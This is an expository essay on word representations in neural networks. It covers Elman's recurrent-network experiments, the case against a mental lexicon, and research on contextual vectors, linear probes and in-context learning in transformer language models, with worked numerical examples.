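But this test has a more serious form of the problem that Plate described. Elman again used averages, and he reports checking individual tokens only for the trained words. The templates put about 78 per cent of the occurrences of human nouns at the start of a sentence. As Elman says of nouns in this position, the earlier sentences give no useful information except that a noun comes next. The context therefore gave no basis for placing a single zog in this position nearer to "man" than to "cat". It pointed specifically to a human noun only in sentences like "woman chase zog", because in the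 templates people chase people and animals chase animals.

The average vector for "zog" might still fall among the human nouns because "zog" had the same mix of positions as "man". Animal nouns start a sentence about 67 per cent of the time, object nouns 25 per cent, and food nouns never. Averaging over many sentences turns these proportions into a stable difference between the classes, even if no single vector reveals the class. Comparing individual tokens of "zog" and "man" in the same contexts, and repeating the test with the untrained network, could check this.

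It is also unclear whether the network could have used zog as a human noun, because Elman ignored the outputs and analysed only the hidden vectors. If the network had used zog like "man", it should have predicted verbs such as "think" after a zog at the start of a sentence. Without that result, the experiment shows where zog was in the hidden space but not whether that position affected the network's predictions.

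The network could not have predicted the word zog. If zog's output unit was also a spare one, its correct value had been 0 at every step, so training had pushed it towards staying off. Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, describes the input of Elman's network as a single variable, the current word, spread over many units. Training the weights of the "man" unit does not train those of the zog unit. The context units compensate for this when zog is the input, because their weights are trained and they respond to the same preceding words whichever word follows. They do not help the network predict zog, because each output word has its own weights.

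If the network passed all the token checks and the output test, it would have a working concept of a class of nouns, defined by which words can come before and after them. We call that class "human" because we know what the words mean. The templates treat "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" alike, so the training signal contains nothing about sex or age, and zog could just as well have meant "woman". Any difference between the four words in the hidden layer comes from the random starting weights and the random choice of sentences.

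Training on a longer and more varied text would separate many of these words, since real sentences about men and women differ. But the network still would not connect any of the words to a person. Elman quotes McClelland, who compared the task to learning a language by listening to the radio.

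## Elman's sentence network and words as cues

Elman's first word experiment used sentences of two or three words, so the network never had to match a verb to a subject several words back, as English often requires. In "boys who Mary chases feed cats", "feed" is plural because of "boys", even though the nearer noun, "Mary", is singular. In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Elman (1991) trained another recurrent network on sentences with relative clauses and tracked its hidden activity from word to word.

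### Agreement across a clause

The vocabulary has four nouns (boy, girl, cat and dog) and six verbs, each with a singular and a plural form, as well as "John", "Mary", "who" and a full stop. "Chase" and "feed" require an object, "see" and "hear" can take one, and "walk" and "live" cannot. The four nouns can take relative clauses, and the nouns inside those clauses can take their own, as in "boys who girls who dogs chase see hear".

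Each word again has its own unit among the 26 input units. Elman put a layer of ten units between the input and the 70 hidden units, and another layer of ten between the hidden units and the 26 outputs. The network also has 70 context units.

In pilot runs, the network failed to learn when it was trained on the full range of sentences from the start. Elman therefore trained it in four phases, each with five passes through 10,000 sentences. The share of sentences with relative clauses rose from zero to 25, 50 and finally 75 per cent, and the mean length rose from about 3.5 to 6 words, counting the full stop. On new sentences like those in the last phase, the mean cosine between the outputs and the observed probabilities of the next word was 0.852. The earlier network had reached 0.916, but on much simpler sentences and on its own training data.

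After "boys who Mary chases", the network activated plural verbs, as the grammar requires. (Elman writes "singular" here, which must be a slip, because he adds that the verb agrees with the first noun.) The network did not predict another noun. "Chases" needs an object, which would follow it in a simple sentence, but here "boys" is already the object. Elman describes his examples as representative, but he gives no overall rate of correct agreement.

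### A sentence as a path

To see how the network kept track of number, Elman again saved the trained network's hidden vector after every word. PCA then gave him 70 directions, e₁ to e₇₀, ordered by how much the states vary along them. After word t, the position of the state along direction k is

z_k(t) = e_k · (h(t) − h̄),

where h̄ is the average hidden vector. The positions after successive words form the sentence's path. In the two-unit example from the previous section, "chase boy" took the hidden layer to (0.27, 0.73) and then to (0.75, 0.72). If h̄ is (0.5, 0.5) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the path runs from 0.05 to 0.33.

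The second component reflected whether the main subject was singular or plural. The paths of "boy hears boys" and "boys hear boys" differed slightly after the first word and converged after the verb. Elman then compared "boy who boys chase chases boy" with "boys who boys chase chase boy", neither of which had occurred in training. The last column of the table follows from the grammar.

| Latest word | Paths on the second component | Does the first noun's number affect the next word? |
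|---|---|---|
| boy / boys | apart | yes, if a verb follows |
| who | apart | yes, if a verb follows |
| boys | apart | no |
| chase | apart | yes, the main verb comes next |
| chases / chase | together | no |
| boy | together | no |

The network kept the distinction as long as it could affect the rest of the sentence, and dropped it afterwards. The paths came together after "chases" in one sentence and "chase" in the other, even though the words differ, because the two sentences continue in the same way from there.

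Untrained weights are unlikely to explain this. Suppose a single hidden unit carries the difference by feeding back to itself with weight u. The slope of the S-shaped function is y(1 − y), which is at most 0.25, so each shared word multiplies a small difference by at most u/4. With u = 2, at most an eighth of the difference would remain after the three words "who boys chase". To keep all of it, u would have to be at least 4. Several units could carry the difference together, but with small random weights it would still fade. Elman did not test whether the network uses the second component, for instance by changing the state along it and checking whether the predicted verb changed.

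For relative clauses, Elman plotted the first component against the eleventh. In "boy chases boy", the subject is at the lower left, the verb is above it and further left, and the object is near the upper middle. The main clause of "boy who chases boy chases boy" has the same shape, and the relative clause repeats it further left and slightly lower, so "boy" appears in three places and "chases" in two. The eleventh component accounts for less variance than ten others, so a plot of the first two would have missed part of this structure.

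Each further clause shifted the pattern, and after about three levels the representation degraded, because the network stores everything it retains about the sentence in 70 numbers. (Language models with attention can instead draw directly on the vectors of earlier words.) The loss matters most when a clause interrupts another clause whose verb is still to come. The network gave the two relative clauses in "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy" different positions, even though no later word depends on the earlier clauses and it could have represented both relative clauses identically.

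### Histories that end in the same state

Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), in *Graded State Machines*, studied this surplus of history in a simpler language, which the psychologist Arthur Reber had used in experiments on human learning. A finite-state grammar generates its strings. This is a machine with a fixed number of states, in which each letter leads from one state to the next:

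| State | Possible letters and where they lead |
|---|---|
| 0 (start) | T to 1, P to 2 |
| 1 | S to 1, X to 3 |
| 2 | T to 2, V to 4 |
| 3 | X to 2, S to 5 |
| 4 | P to 3, V to 5 |
| 5 | end of string |

The strings TX, TSX and TSSX all lead to state 3, from which the same continuations are possible. Perfect prediction therefore requires only the current state. The last letter alone is not enough, because each letter occurs in two places in the grammar.

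In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber and his co-authors trained a recurrent network with three hidden units on 60,000 strings, then tested it on 70,000 random strings, of which 0.3 per cent were grammatical. They counted a string as accepted if the network gave each successive letter and the end marker an activation above 0.3. The network accepted every grammatical string and rejected all the others.

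The network's hidden vectors formed one cluster for each state of the grammar, regardless of the latest letter. But within the cluster for state 5, strings ending in VV, PS and SXS had separate branches, even though the only correct prediction after each of them is the end of the string. A larger network with 15 hidden units predicted just as well, but its vectors for some states fell into several distinct clusters. A system can therefore behave exactly like a machine with six states without having six internal patterns.

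Training did not create these traces of the path, since in a smaller version of the grammar the untrained network's vectors already reflected the preceding letters. After 100 passes through the data, the network responded to each letter in nearly the same way wherever it occurred. By 700 passes, its vectors for the two occurrences of a letter differed again. The recurrent connections carry information about earlier letters, and learning to predict first suppresses that information and then recovers the parts that reduce the error.

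The leftover history can become useful when the task changes. When Servan-Schreiber and colleagues limited strings to eight letters, the correct prediction in state 4 depended on how many letters had come before. After TSSXXV, which has six letters, both P and V are possible, and the network gave them activations of 0.54 and 0.48. After TSSSXXV, which has seven, a P would make the string too long, because at least one more letter must follow it. The network gave P an activation of 0.02 and V 0.97.

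A network loses information about an early input more easily when that information doesn't help it predict the inputs that follow. In another task, the first letter of each string was T or P, the last letter had to match it, and a shortened version of Reber's grammar generated the letters in between. After 900,000 training strings, the network clearly favoured the correct last letter in 75 per cent of tests, the wrong one in 6.3 per cent, and neither in the other 18.7 per cent. Another network trained on strings in which one transition in the middle section was more likely after T and another was more likely after P. It got 100 per cent right, even on test strings from the original version, where the middle gave no clue to the last letter. This helps to explain Elman's result. The number of the first noun helps the network predict what comes right after "who", so it learns to keep that information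 before it reaches the main verb.

### Words as operations on a state

Elman concluded in 1991 that words are cues that guide a network through grammatical states, rather than building blocks that it assembles. He compared them to the numbers of a combination lock, whose effect depends on the numbers entered before. In *An alternative view of the mental lexicon* (2004), he applied the idea to people and described words as stimuli that act directly on mental states. In *On the Meaning of Words and Dinosaur Bones* (2009), he proposed abolishing the mental lexicon, the store of entries in which most theories place a word's sound, grammar and meaning. He returned to the proposal in *Lexical knowledge without a lexicon?* (2011).

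The 2009 article illustrates his idea using a network with two hidden units, which Paul Rodriguez, Janet Wiles and Elman had trained on strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's. Each a moves the network's state closer to one fixed point, and each b moves it further from another at the inverse rate. If an a halves a distance and a b doubles it, three a's reduce a starting distance of 1 to 1/8, and exactly three b's restore it. The network then predicts a new string. Each letter changes the state directly, without the network looking up an entry for it.

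### Evidence from readers

Elman's case against the human lexicon rests on experiments about what readers expect after a verb. Some of the results are easy to explain with a richer lexicon. For example, readers expect an object after "the cop arrested", but after "the criminal arrested" they are more likely to expect a continuation like "by the policeman". The entry for "arrest" could list who typically makes arrests and who typically gets arrested.

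Elman considers results about combinations of words harder to accommodate. Klinton Bicknell and colleagues had people read sentences one word at a time, pressing a key for each word. The sentences paired each agent with each object, as in "the journalist checked the spelling of his latest report" and "the mechanic checked the spelling of his latest report". People read the less typical pairing more slowly, but only at the word after "spelling". The delay could have meant that readers use their knowledge about mechanics late, so the researchers repeated the experiment with brain recordings. The object itself produced a larger N400, a response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after an unexpected word, in the less typical pairing.

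Kazunaga Matsuki and colleagues varied the instrument named in a sentence. After "Susan used the scissors to cut the expensive", people read "wood" more slowly than "paper", and when "saw" replaced "scissors", the pattern reversed. "Scissors" alone did not speed up responses to "paper", so a direct association between the two nouns does not explain the effect. In a third study, a preceding story changed which object readers expected. Shoppers normally save money and lifeguards save people, but in a story about a disaster, readers expected both to save people.

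Even the form of the verb affects how people interpret a pronoun. When people continued "John handed a book to Bob. He …", they took "he" to be John about half the time. When the verb was "was handing", they did so 70 per cent of the time.

Elman argues that a lexicon can't store all of this. With 50 agents, 20 instruments and 10 kinds of situation, the entry for "cut" would already need 10,000 sets of expectations. The three studies of agents, instruments and stories were unpublished when he wrote, and he reports the direction of the reading-time effects but not their size. The studies are still good evidence that readers quickly combine a verb with what they know about events. They do not show that readers do this without retrieving a stored meaning, since readers could retrieve one and combine it with the context within the same 400 milliseconds.

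### What denying a lexicon adds

The two views are closer than the word "abolish" suggests. If s(t) is the state after word t, a theory with a lexicon can be written as

s(t) = G( s(t − 1), m(word) ),

where m(word) is a stored entry. Elman's theory is s(t) = F( s(t − 1), word ). But his 1991 network has the first form. The ten units between the input and the hidden layer receive nothing except the current word, so "boy" produces the same ten activity levels in every sentence, much as Colin did in Hinton's person units. Training shaped those levels, and they are the only way "boy" can affect the rest of the network. One could print them as a table with a row for each word.

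Elman writes that the network has no representations of words in isolation, but by "representation" he means the 70-unit state after a word. He did not analyse the ten-unit layer. One can deny that its patterns are meanings, because they have no effect until they combine with a context, but they are word-specific, stored and stable across contexts. The a's and b's raise the same difficulty, since "a halves the distance, b doubles it" is a lexicon with two entries, each naming an operation.

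The hidden states also retain more of the word than the lock comparison implies. An open lock does not reveal the last number entered, but in Elman's 1990 experiment every occurrence of a word fell within that word's own branch of the tree, so one could identify the latest word from the state. This rules out the idea that words lose their identity in their contexts. It doesn't show that a word has a context-free meaning, because a state that merely echoed the input would also identify the word.

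The remaining part of Elman's proposal is a claim about where knowledge is kept. He holds that what people know about how surgeons and lumberjacks cut things lies in the connections that process every word, rather than in the entry for "cut", and that no boundary separates it from knowledge of the world. This claim is substantive, and it avoids the 10,000 sets of expectations. However, a defender of the lexicon can avoid them too, by storing a modest entry for "cut" and leaving the rest to general knowledge of events. Ray Jackendoff, the linguist whose definition of the lexicon Elman quotes, has a theory in which separate components for syntax and meaning work in parallel. Elman concedes that such a theory might explain all his data if the components could interact immediately, and that there may be no test that distinguishes it from his own. He defends his view partly as a better guide to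 research, since it leads people to look for early effects of context.

Other theories keep stored items because they explain grammar as a way of combining them. Clark (2020), in *The Evolvability of Words*, explains that minimalism, Noam Chomsky's research programme, treats lexical items as bundles of features that a single operation joins into larger structures. Elman's network handles agreement without such an operation, but only in a language of 24 items and to a depth of about three clauses.

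Researchers who study word learning also still assume a mental store of words. *Exploring the role of meaning in non-Māori speakers' 'proto-lexicon'* discusses New Zealanders who hear Māori regularly but do not speak it. They can use about 70 Māori words, but they implicitly know more than a thousand words or parts of words, mostly without their meanings. This is naturally described as a memory of word forms to which meanings can later be attached. Elman could answer that a system trained to predict sounds would also become sensitive to familiar sequences, as his networks did when their errors rose at the boundaries between words. His account also allows words to have effects on sound and grammar, so it accommodates the finding more easily than a view on which knowing a word consists entirely in its effect on meaning.

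*From Lexicon to Flexicon* takes a middle position. It agrees that picturing the lexicon as a static dictionary has held back research, particularly on how a person's vocabulary changes with a second language, but still describes words as something people have in their minds. Elman's experiments give good reason to think of the dictionary's entries as flexible, but much less reason to think there are no entries at all.

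## Words in context in large language models

Elman argued that a word acts directly on a mental state and has no stored entry. Current language models combine this idea with stored entries. Each word enters the model as a fixed vector, which the surrounding words then change layer by layer. Researchers can measure how much the vector changes, but they disagree about whether anything that stays the same should be called the word's concept.

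### How attention changes a vector

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector for each. The word "bank" starts with the same vector in every sentence, apart from information about its position.

The vector then passes through a stack of layers, from 12 in the smallest GPT-2 model to 64 in Qwen2.5-32B. Each layer adds two updates to the vector. Attention computes the first using information from other positions in the text, and a small feed-forward network then computes the second for each position separately. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) takes its value after each layer as the representation of a word in its context.

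To compute attention, the layer multiplies the vector x_i at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. The weight that position i gives to position j is

a_ij = exp(q_i·k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i·k_m / √d),

where d is the number of entries in a query. The weights at each position are positive and add up to 1. The layer uses them to average the values, and adds the result to the running vector:

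x_i → x_i + Σ_j a_ij v_j.

The textbook formula softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V gives the sum for all positions at once. A real layer runs several of these calculations in parallel and multiplies the results by another learned matrix before adding them.

Suppose the vectors have two dimensions, roughly "water" and "money". "River" is (2, 0), "loan" is (0, 2), "bank" is (1, 1) and "the" is (0, 0). To keep the arithmetic short, let queries, keys and values equal the vectors themselves. In "the river bank", the scores of "bank" with "the", "river" and "bank" are 0, 1.41 and 1.41, so the weights are 0.108, 0.446 and 0.446. The weighted average is (1.34, 0.45), and adding it to (1, 1) moves "bank" towards "river". In "the loan bank", the same steps move "bank" towards "loan".

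| | Vector for "bank" | Cosine with "river" | Cosine with "loan" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before attention | (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| After "the river" | (2.34, 1.45) | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| After "the loan" | (1.45, 2.34) | 0.53 | 0.85 |

In GPT-2 and most current models, a position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. In "the bank of the river", the word "river" therefore cannot affect the vector at "bank", and only positions from "river" onward can combine the two words. BERT, which Google released in 2018, lets each position receive information from later positions as well.

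### No single state, but no way back

Elman's sentence network had a single state, whereas a transformer keeps a separate vector for every position. The transformer therefore does not have to carry information about whether a distant subject is singular or plural through each of the words in between.

The starting vectors serve the same purpose as the ten-unit layer in Elman's network, which gave "boy" the same activity in every sentence. In both designs, each word type has a stored pattern, which context changes into a pattern for the particular token. But Elman's network feeds its finished state back in at the next word, whereas information in a transformer passes only from lower layers to higher ones. For example, layer 10 at a later word can use the vector that layer 9 produced for "bank", but not the one that layer 30 produces.

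In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) trace some misunderstandings to this restriction. They gave a Gemma 2 model prompts like "I am holding a fishing rod. I see a bank" and asked two separate questions: whether the bank was a geographical feature, and whether it was a financial institution. The model had to answer both correctly to succeed, so guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell sharply when they inserted unrelated sentences from Wikipedia. Blocking attention to the fishing rod reduced accuracy only in roughly the first half of the layers. By the later layers, the model had already incorporated its interpretation of "bank" into its representation of the question.

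They also copied the vector at "bank" from a later layer back into an earlier one, which made more answers correct. They counted a success if any of the many pairs of layers they tried gave the correct answer, which inflates the gain, but repeated attempts with random noise helped far less. This is good evidence that the model uses the changes that context makes to a word's vector.

### The narrow cone

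In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured how much a word's vector changed between contexts in BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older recurrent model. The obvious measure is the average cosine between a word's vectors in different sentences, which would be 1 if context had no effect.

Vectors in these models lie in a narrow cone. In GPT-2, two randomly chosen words had an average cosine of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. A large component that all words share can cause this. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99, but without the shared 10 their cosine is 0. If random words average 0.99, a word whose vectors in different contexts average 0.95 is less similar to itself than to a random word. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average for random words from each similarity score. By the corrected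 measure, words depended more on context in higher layers. "The", "of" and "to" were among the most variable words, although they have few senses, so the variation can't come only from switching between dictionary meanings.

The study's best-known figure is that one fixed vector explains, on average, less than 5 per cent of the variance in a word's vectors. The measure is the first principal component's share of the variance, σ₁² / Σσ_i², again minus a baseline for random words.

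This figure probably means less than it seems to. If vectors have equal lengths and an average cosine of 0.6, a single direction must account for at least 60 per cent of their total squared length. Yet the share for GPT-2 before correction was only about 30 per cent, probably because the calculation first subtracted each word's average vector, as PCA normally does. If so, the result shows that a word's vectors scatter in many directions around their average, but not that the average is a poor summary of them. Fixed vectors that Ethayarajh extracted from BERT's first layer did better than GloVe, a standard set of fixed word vectors, on most tests of word meaning.

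Similarity scores can mislead in newer models too, because two vectors for "bank" can be similar and still lead to different next words. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, followed ambiguous words through GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. The vectors for two meanings were furthest apart in the middle layers and then partly converged, but the resulting predictions differed most in the final layers. They confirmed with activation patching that the small late differences between vectors determined the output.

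### A concept as one direction

Even if a word has no fixed vector, its attributes might have fixed directions, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. In this literature, "concept" usually means an attribute, such as being in Spanish, rather than a word. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) describes one way to find the direction, which is to average the differences between pairs like "good" and "bueno" or "bad" and "malo". If "good" is at (1, 2) and "bueno" at (4, 3), while "bad" is at (1, −2) and "malo" at (4.2, −1.2), the average difference is (3.1, 0.9).

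*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a stricter definition, which it takes from work by Kiho Park and colleagues. Moving the model's internal vector ℓ along the direction for an attribute must make that attribute more likely in the output. For any causally unrelated attribute z, the move must change nothing:

Pr(z | ℓ + αℓ_m) = Pr(z | ℓ),

where ℓ_m is the direction and α is a positive number. A Spanish direction should turn "good" into "bueno" without turning singular nouns into plural ones.

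The evidence for such directions includes a "truth direction" that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a simple linear probe based on it separates true statements from false ones across many topics.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims. A direction can be a displacement added to a vector, or a set of weights used to read an attribute from it. Stretching the space changes displacements and weights differently, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits Park and colleagues with uniting several such definitions, but this requires a suitable inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles. Some concepts also need more than one dimension. The days of the week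 form a circle, and Yao and colleagues point out that no single direction captures it.

### Context as a displacement

In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) dispute the view that a concept is a stable vector that context merely disturbs. They studied 23 models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. All were base models, trained only to predict text, not to act as assistants.

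They treat a concept as the cloud of points that a word produces in different contexts, much like Elman's region for "boy". For 40 words they built the clouds from 100 Wikipedia passages each. To measure movement, they needed the same contexts for every word, so they used prompt templates. The neutral one is "Thinking of the following concept: w." Five others direct attention to the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes or general knowledge about it. If r(w, τ) is the vector of word w in template τ, and τ₀ is the neutral template, the displacement is

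φ(w, τ) = r(w, τ) − r(w, τ₀).

Each template yields about 1,000 displacements, one for each word. If context worked like a single steering vector, these displacements would all be the same. In the four models for which Hu and colleagues report the figures, the leading principal component explained only 7 to 15 per cent of the variance in the displacements' directions.

Like the 5 per cent for GPT-2, this result depends on what the calculation leaves out. PCA works on deviations from the average, so it ignores any shift that all words share. If two words move by (3, 1) and (3, −1), they mostly move together, but PCA attributes all the variance to the second coordinate. The study also reports the angles between the displacements and their mean direction, which do reflect the shared shift. These were typically 38 to 50 degrees, whereas random directions in a space this large would lie about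 90 degrees from the mean direction. The angles imply that, when the displacements are scaled to equal size, at least 42 to 63 per cent of their squared length falls along one shared direction. A single vector therefore captures much of a template's effect, and the finding that no direction dominates applies to the rest, which differs from word to word.

The word-specific part is partly predictable from a word's concreteness and lexical density. Words that people rated as more concrete moved in directions closer to the average, with correlations of −0.21 to −0.41 between concreteness and the angle from the mean. Lexical density is a word's average similarity to other words in an older set of fixed vectors. Words in dense neighbourhoods moved less, with correlations of −0.22 to −0.32. Hu and colleagues had chosen words whose concreteness and density were almost uncorrelated, so neither result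 is a by-product of the other.

### Predicting one model's displacements from another's

To test whether models share this pattern, Hu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B to predict displacements in three other models. They held out a fifth of the words and predicted each one's displacement in another model by taking a weighted average of the remaining words' displacements in that model. They weighted each remaining word by how similar its displacement in Qwen was to the held-out word's.

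Suppose "dog" is one of the words set aside, and its displacement in Qwen has a cosine of 0.8 with that of "cat" and 0.2 with that of "law". If "cat" moves by (1, 0) in Llama and "law" by (0, 1), the prediction for "dog" in Llama is (0.8, 0.2). The prediction uses only the similarities from Qwen, so it doesn't require matching Qwen's dimensions to Llama's.

The predictions were clearly better than those from shuffled weights, which were close to useless. This held for both how far each word moved relative to others and its direction after subtracting the average displacement. The direction result is more important because the shift that all words share could not have produced it. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, also had displacement patterns closer to those of the largest Qwen model (r = 0.78), which fits the broader claim that models converge on one geometry.

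### Do the relations persist?

Psychologists have long puzzled over how concepts can be both stable and flexible. Hu and colleagues answer that a concept's position moves with context while its relations to other concepts stay consistent. Their own equations show how demanding this is. If words i and j start at r_i and r_j and a template moves them by φ_i and φ_j, the vector between them becomes

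(r_i − r_j) + (φ_i − φ_j).

The relation between two words stays exactly the same only if both move by the same amount in the same direction, and the study's main finding is that they don't. The more their movements differ, the more the relations within a model have to change, unless the differences are small compared with the original distances.

The study compared different models using the same template, but did not compare templates within one model. For most pairs of models, the similarities between words matched closely, with CKA above 0.7 at most depths. This is evidence that the similarities are stable between networks, but it doesn't show whether they are stable across contexts. A direct test would compare the distances among the same words under the neutral and "typical situation" templates in one model.

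The link with meaning is also modest. A correlation of −0.41 accounts for about 17 per cent of the variance in ranks, and one of −0.22 for about 5 per cent, so most of the variation in how words move remains unexplained. The correlation between concreteness and the size of the displacement changes from slightly negative in early layers to slightly positive in later ones.

Another weakness is that the templates don't specify which sense of a word is meant. "Thinking of a typical situation involving bank" could refer to a riverbank or a lender, so the prompts never test the kind of context that changes a word's meaning. The templates also differ in length and wording. Using several paraphrases of each would show how much of a displacement comes from the topic and how much from the phrasing. The Wikipedia passages avoid this problem, but they are used for the clouds of points, not the displacements.

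Storer and Zimmerman (2026), in *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement*, measured displacement in whole sentences. They used RoBERTa, a relative of BERT in which later words can change the vectors of earlier ones, and recomputed a word's vector each time they added another word. Some were garden-path sentences such as "The old man the boats", which readers at first misparse. The vectors showed a disturbance around the word that reveals the mistake. A classifier could tell garden-path sentences from unambiguous versions almost perfectly, but failed when the researchers scrambled the order of the displacements. Even the vector of the first ordinary word reflected the ambiguity. These results make it less likely that structured displacement occurs only in templates, though they provide little evidence about concreteness or about sharing between models.

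Neither study changed a displacement to see whether the model's output would change, so it is unclear whether the models use the word-specific part.

### Directions that hold and directions that flip

Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, intervened, and their results support one direction per concept. They gave five small base models lists of four words from one category, such as sports, and measured how each list displaced the last word's vector from its position when the word stood alone. After they subtracted the average displacement over all lists, the displacements for different lists of sports often converged on the same direction. Lists of typical sports converged after fewer examples than lists that began with unusual ones, which took several.

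They then averaged five displacements for a category, multiplied the result by 50 and added it to the final residual stream of a Gemma 2 model. This raised the probability of other members of the category and lowered the probability of non-members. Subtracting the vector did the opposite, and vectors for other categories or random vectors had little effect. The intervention came just before the output, so it doesn't show how the earlier layers use the direction.

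This result is compatible with the scatter that Hu and colleagues found, because they varied the word within a fixed template, whereas Lepori and colleagues held the category fixed and averaged over lists. A single displacement was still a noisy measure of the category. The pattern of similarities among individual displacements correlated only 0.42 with the pattern among vectors computed from all the category's members, and the order of the words in a list had a considerable effect. The direction seems to represent what the listed words have in common, more like the effect of a relation unit in Rumelhart's network than a fixed representation of "tennis".

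A direction can also change meaning within a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on the 27-billion-weight Gemma 3 to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. When a user declared "opposite day" and the conversation included a few reversed answers, the probe's results also reversed. The researchers suspected that the probe had detected which answer was expected, so they trained a new one that had to work on opposite day too.

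The new probe's ratings reversed in other conversations. In one, the model played a character who claimed that chakras have spiritual power. By the end, the probe rated false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones, though its ratings for basic science questions stayed roughly the same. The model's accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78 per cent to zero. When two characters argued about whether they were conscious, the ratings shifted back and forth as the speaker changed. The effect was much weaker in science fiction stories and in conversations with the smallest model tested.

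A probe that works across many topics can therefore still fail when the context changes, which is evidence against treating its direction as a fixed concept of truth. But Lampinen and colleagues studied only a few conversations and could not confirm that the model used the direction they measured. They think the changes reflect the role the model is playing rather than what it believes. If so, the probe may have tracked what the current character would assert, and the model could still represent what is true in a way the probe missed.

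## Relations redefined in the prompt

A prompt can change how familiar words relate, for example by placing Friday straight after Tuesday. The weights stay fixed while the model processes the prompt, so anything it learns about the new order exists only in its activation vectors. Researchers call this in-context learning. Redefining relations is a stricter test of stability across contexts than the templates in the previous section, because the new relations can contradict the ones learned in training.

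### Words from a hidden grid

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They generated a list of words by moving around the grid one step up, down, left or right at a time and recording the word at each position. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights, only this list to continue, and counted any neighbour of the latest word as correct. As the list grew, the probability the model assigned to valid neighbours rose slowly at first and then steeply.

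The words' vectors changed too. Park and colleagues averaged each word's vectors over the last 50 words of the prompt and applied PCA to the averages. In layer 26 of 32, the words formed the grid when plotted on the first two components, with neighbouring words side by side. In a similar experiment with a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their meanings would suggest, but almost opposite each other around layer 26, matching their positions on the ring.

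### The Dirichlet energy of a ring

To measure how well the vectors fit a graph, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy, the sum of the squared distances between connected words:

E = Σ ‖x_i − x_j‖², taken over all connected pairs i, j,

where x_i is the average vector of word i. (Their own formula counts each connection in both directions, which doubles the total.) The energy is low when neighbours are close together.

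Suppose "apple", "milk", "rock" and "sun" form a ring in that order, so "apple" connects to "milk" and "sun" but not to "rock". If the words are placed in ring order at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, each connection has a squared length of 1, so the energy, which is the sum of these squared lengths, is 4. If "milk" and "rock" swap places, two connections become diagonals with a squared length of 2, and the energy rises to 6.

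The energy also falls if the whole arrangement shrinks, which has nothing to do with the graph. Dividing by the sum over all pairs of words, connected or not, corrects for this:

| Arrangement | Energy | Sum over all six pairs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, in ring order | 4 | 8 | 0.50 |
| Square, "milk" and "rock" swapped | 6 | 8 | 0.75 |
| Half-sized square, in ring order | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
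| All four words at one point | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The lowest-energy patterns explain why PCA can reveal the graph when the energy is low. A pattern gives each word one number, where the numbers average zero and their squares add up to 1. On the ring of four, the lowest energy is 2. Two patterns at right angles reach it, (1, 0, −1, 0)/√2 and (0, 1, 0, −1)/√2, and using them as coordinates puts the words on a square in ring order. The alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 has an energy of 4. Park and colleagues prove that if a layer's vectors minimise the energy without collapsing, their first principal components are the graph's lowest-energy patterns. In Llama, the cosines between the measured and predicted components were 0.93 to 0.95 for the grid and the ring, and about 0.75 for a hexagonal graph.

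### When the words are weekdays

Earlier work found that language models represent the days of the week as a ring in their usual order, though *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes that shape. Park and colleagues shuffled the seven days into a new ring and gave the model random pairs of neighbours from it. The usual ring stayed in the first two principal components. The new ring appeared in the third and fourth, and the energy fell only in those two.

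At first the model predicted days in the usual order, but with enough pairs in the prompt it switched to the new one. The usual order still explained most of the variance in the model's representations, even though it no longer determined the output. Lampinen and colleagues had found a similar mismatch between variance explained and importance.

### By-product or mechanism

In the experiments with unrelated words, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise steeply. Park and colleagues infer that the model first reorganises its representations and then uses them to predict. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. An induction circuit combines two kinds of attention head (a layer's attention heads are its separate attention calculations). Previous-token heads copy information about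 the preceding word into the current word's vector. Induction heads find earlier occurrences of the current word and raise the probability of whatever followed them. After one occurrence of "apple bird", the circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. Consecutive words in a random walk are always neighbours, so the model can give valid answers by copying, without a map of how the words are connected.

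Arditi switched off some of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Heads switched off | Probability on valid neighbours | Grid visible with PCA? |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | yes |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | not reported |
| 32 strongest induction heads | about 0.40 | yes |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | about 0.30 | no |

Without its induction heads, the model kept the grid but lost more than half of its accuracy.

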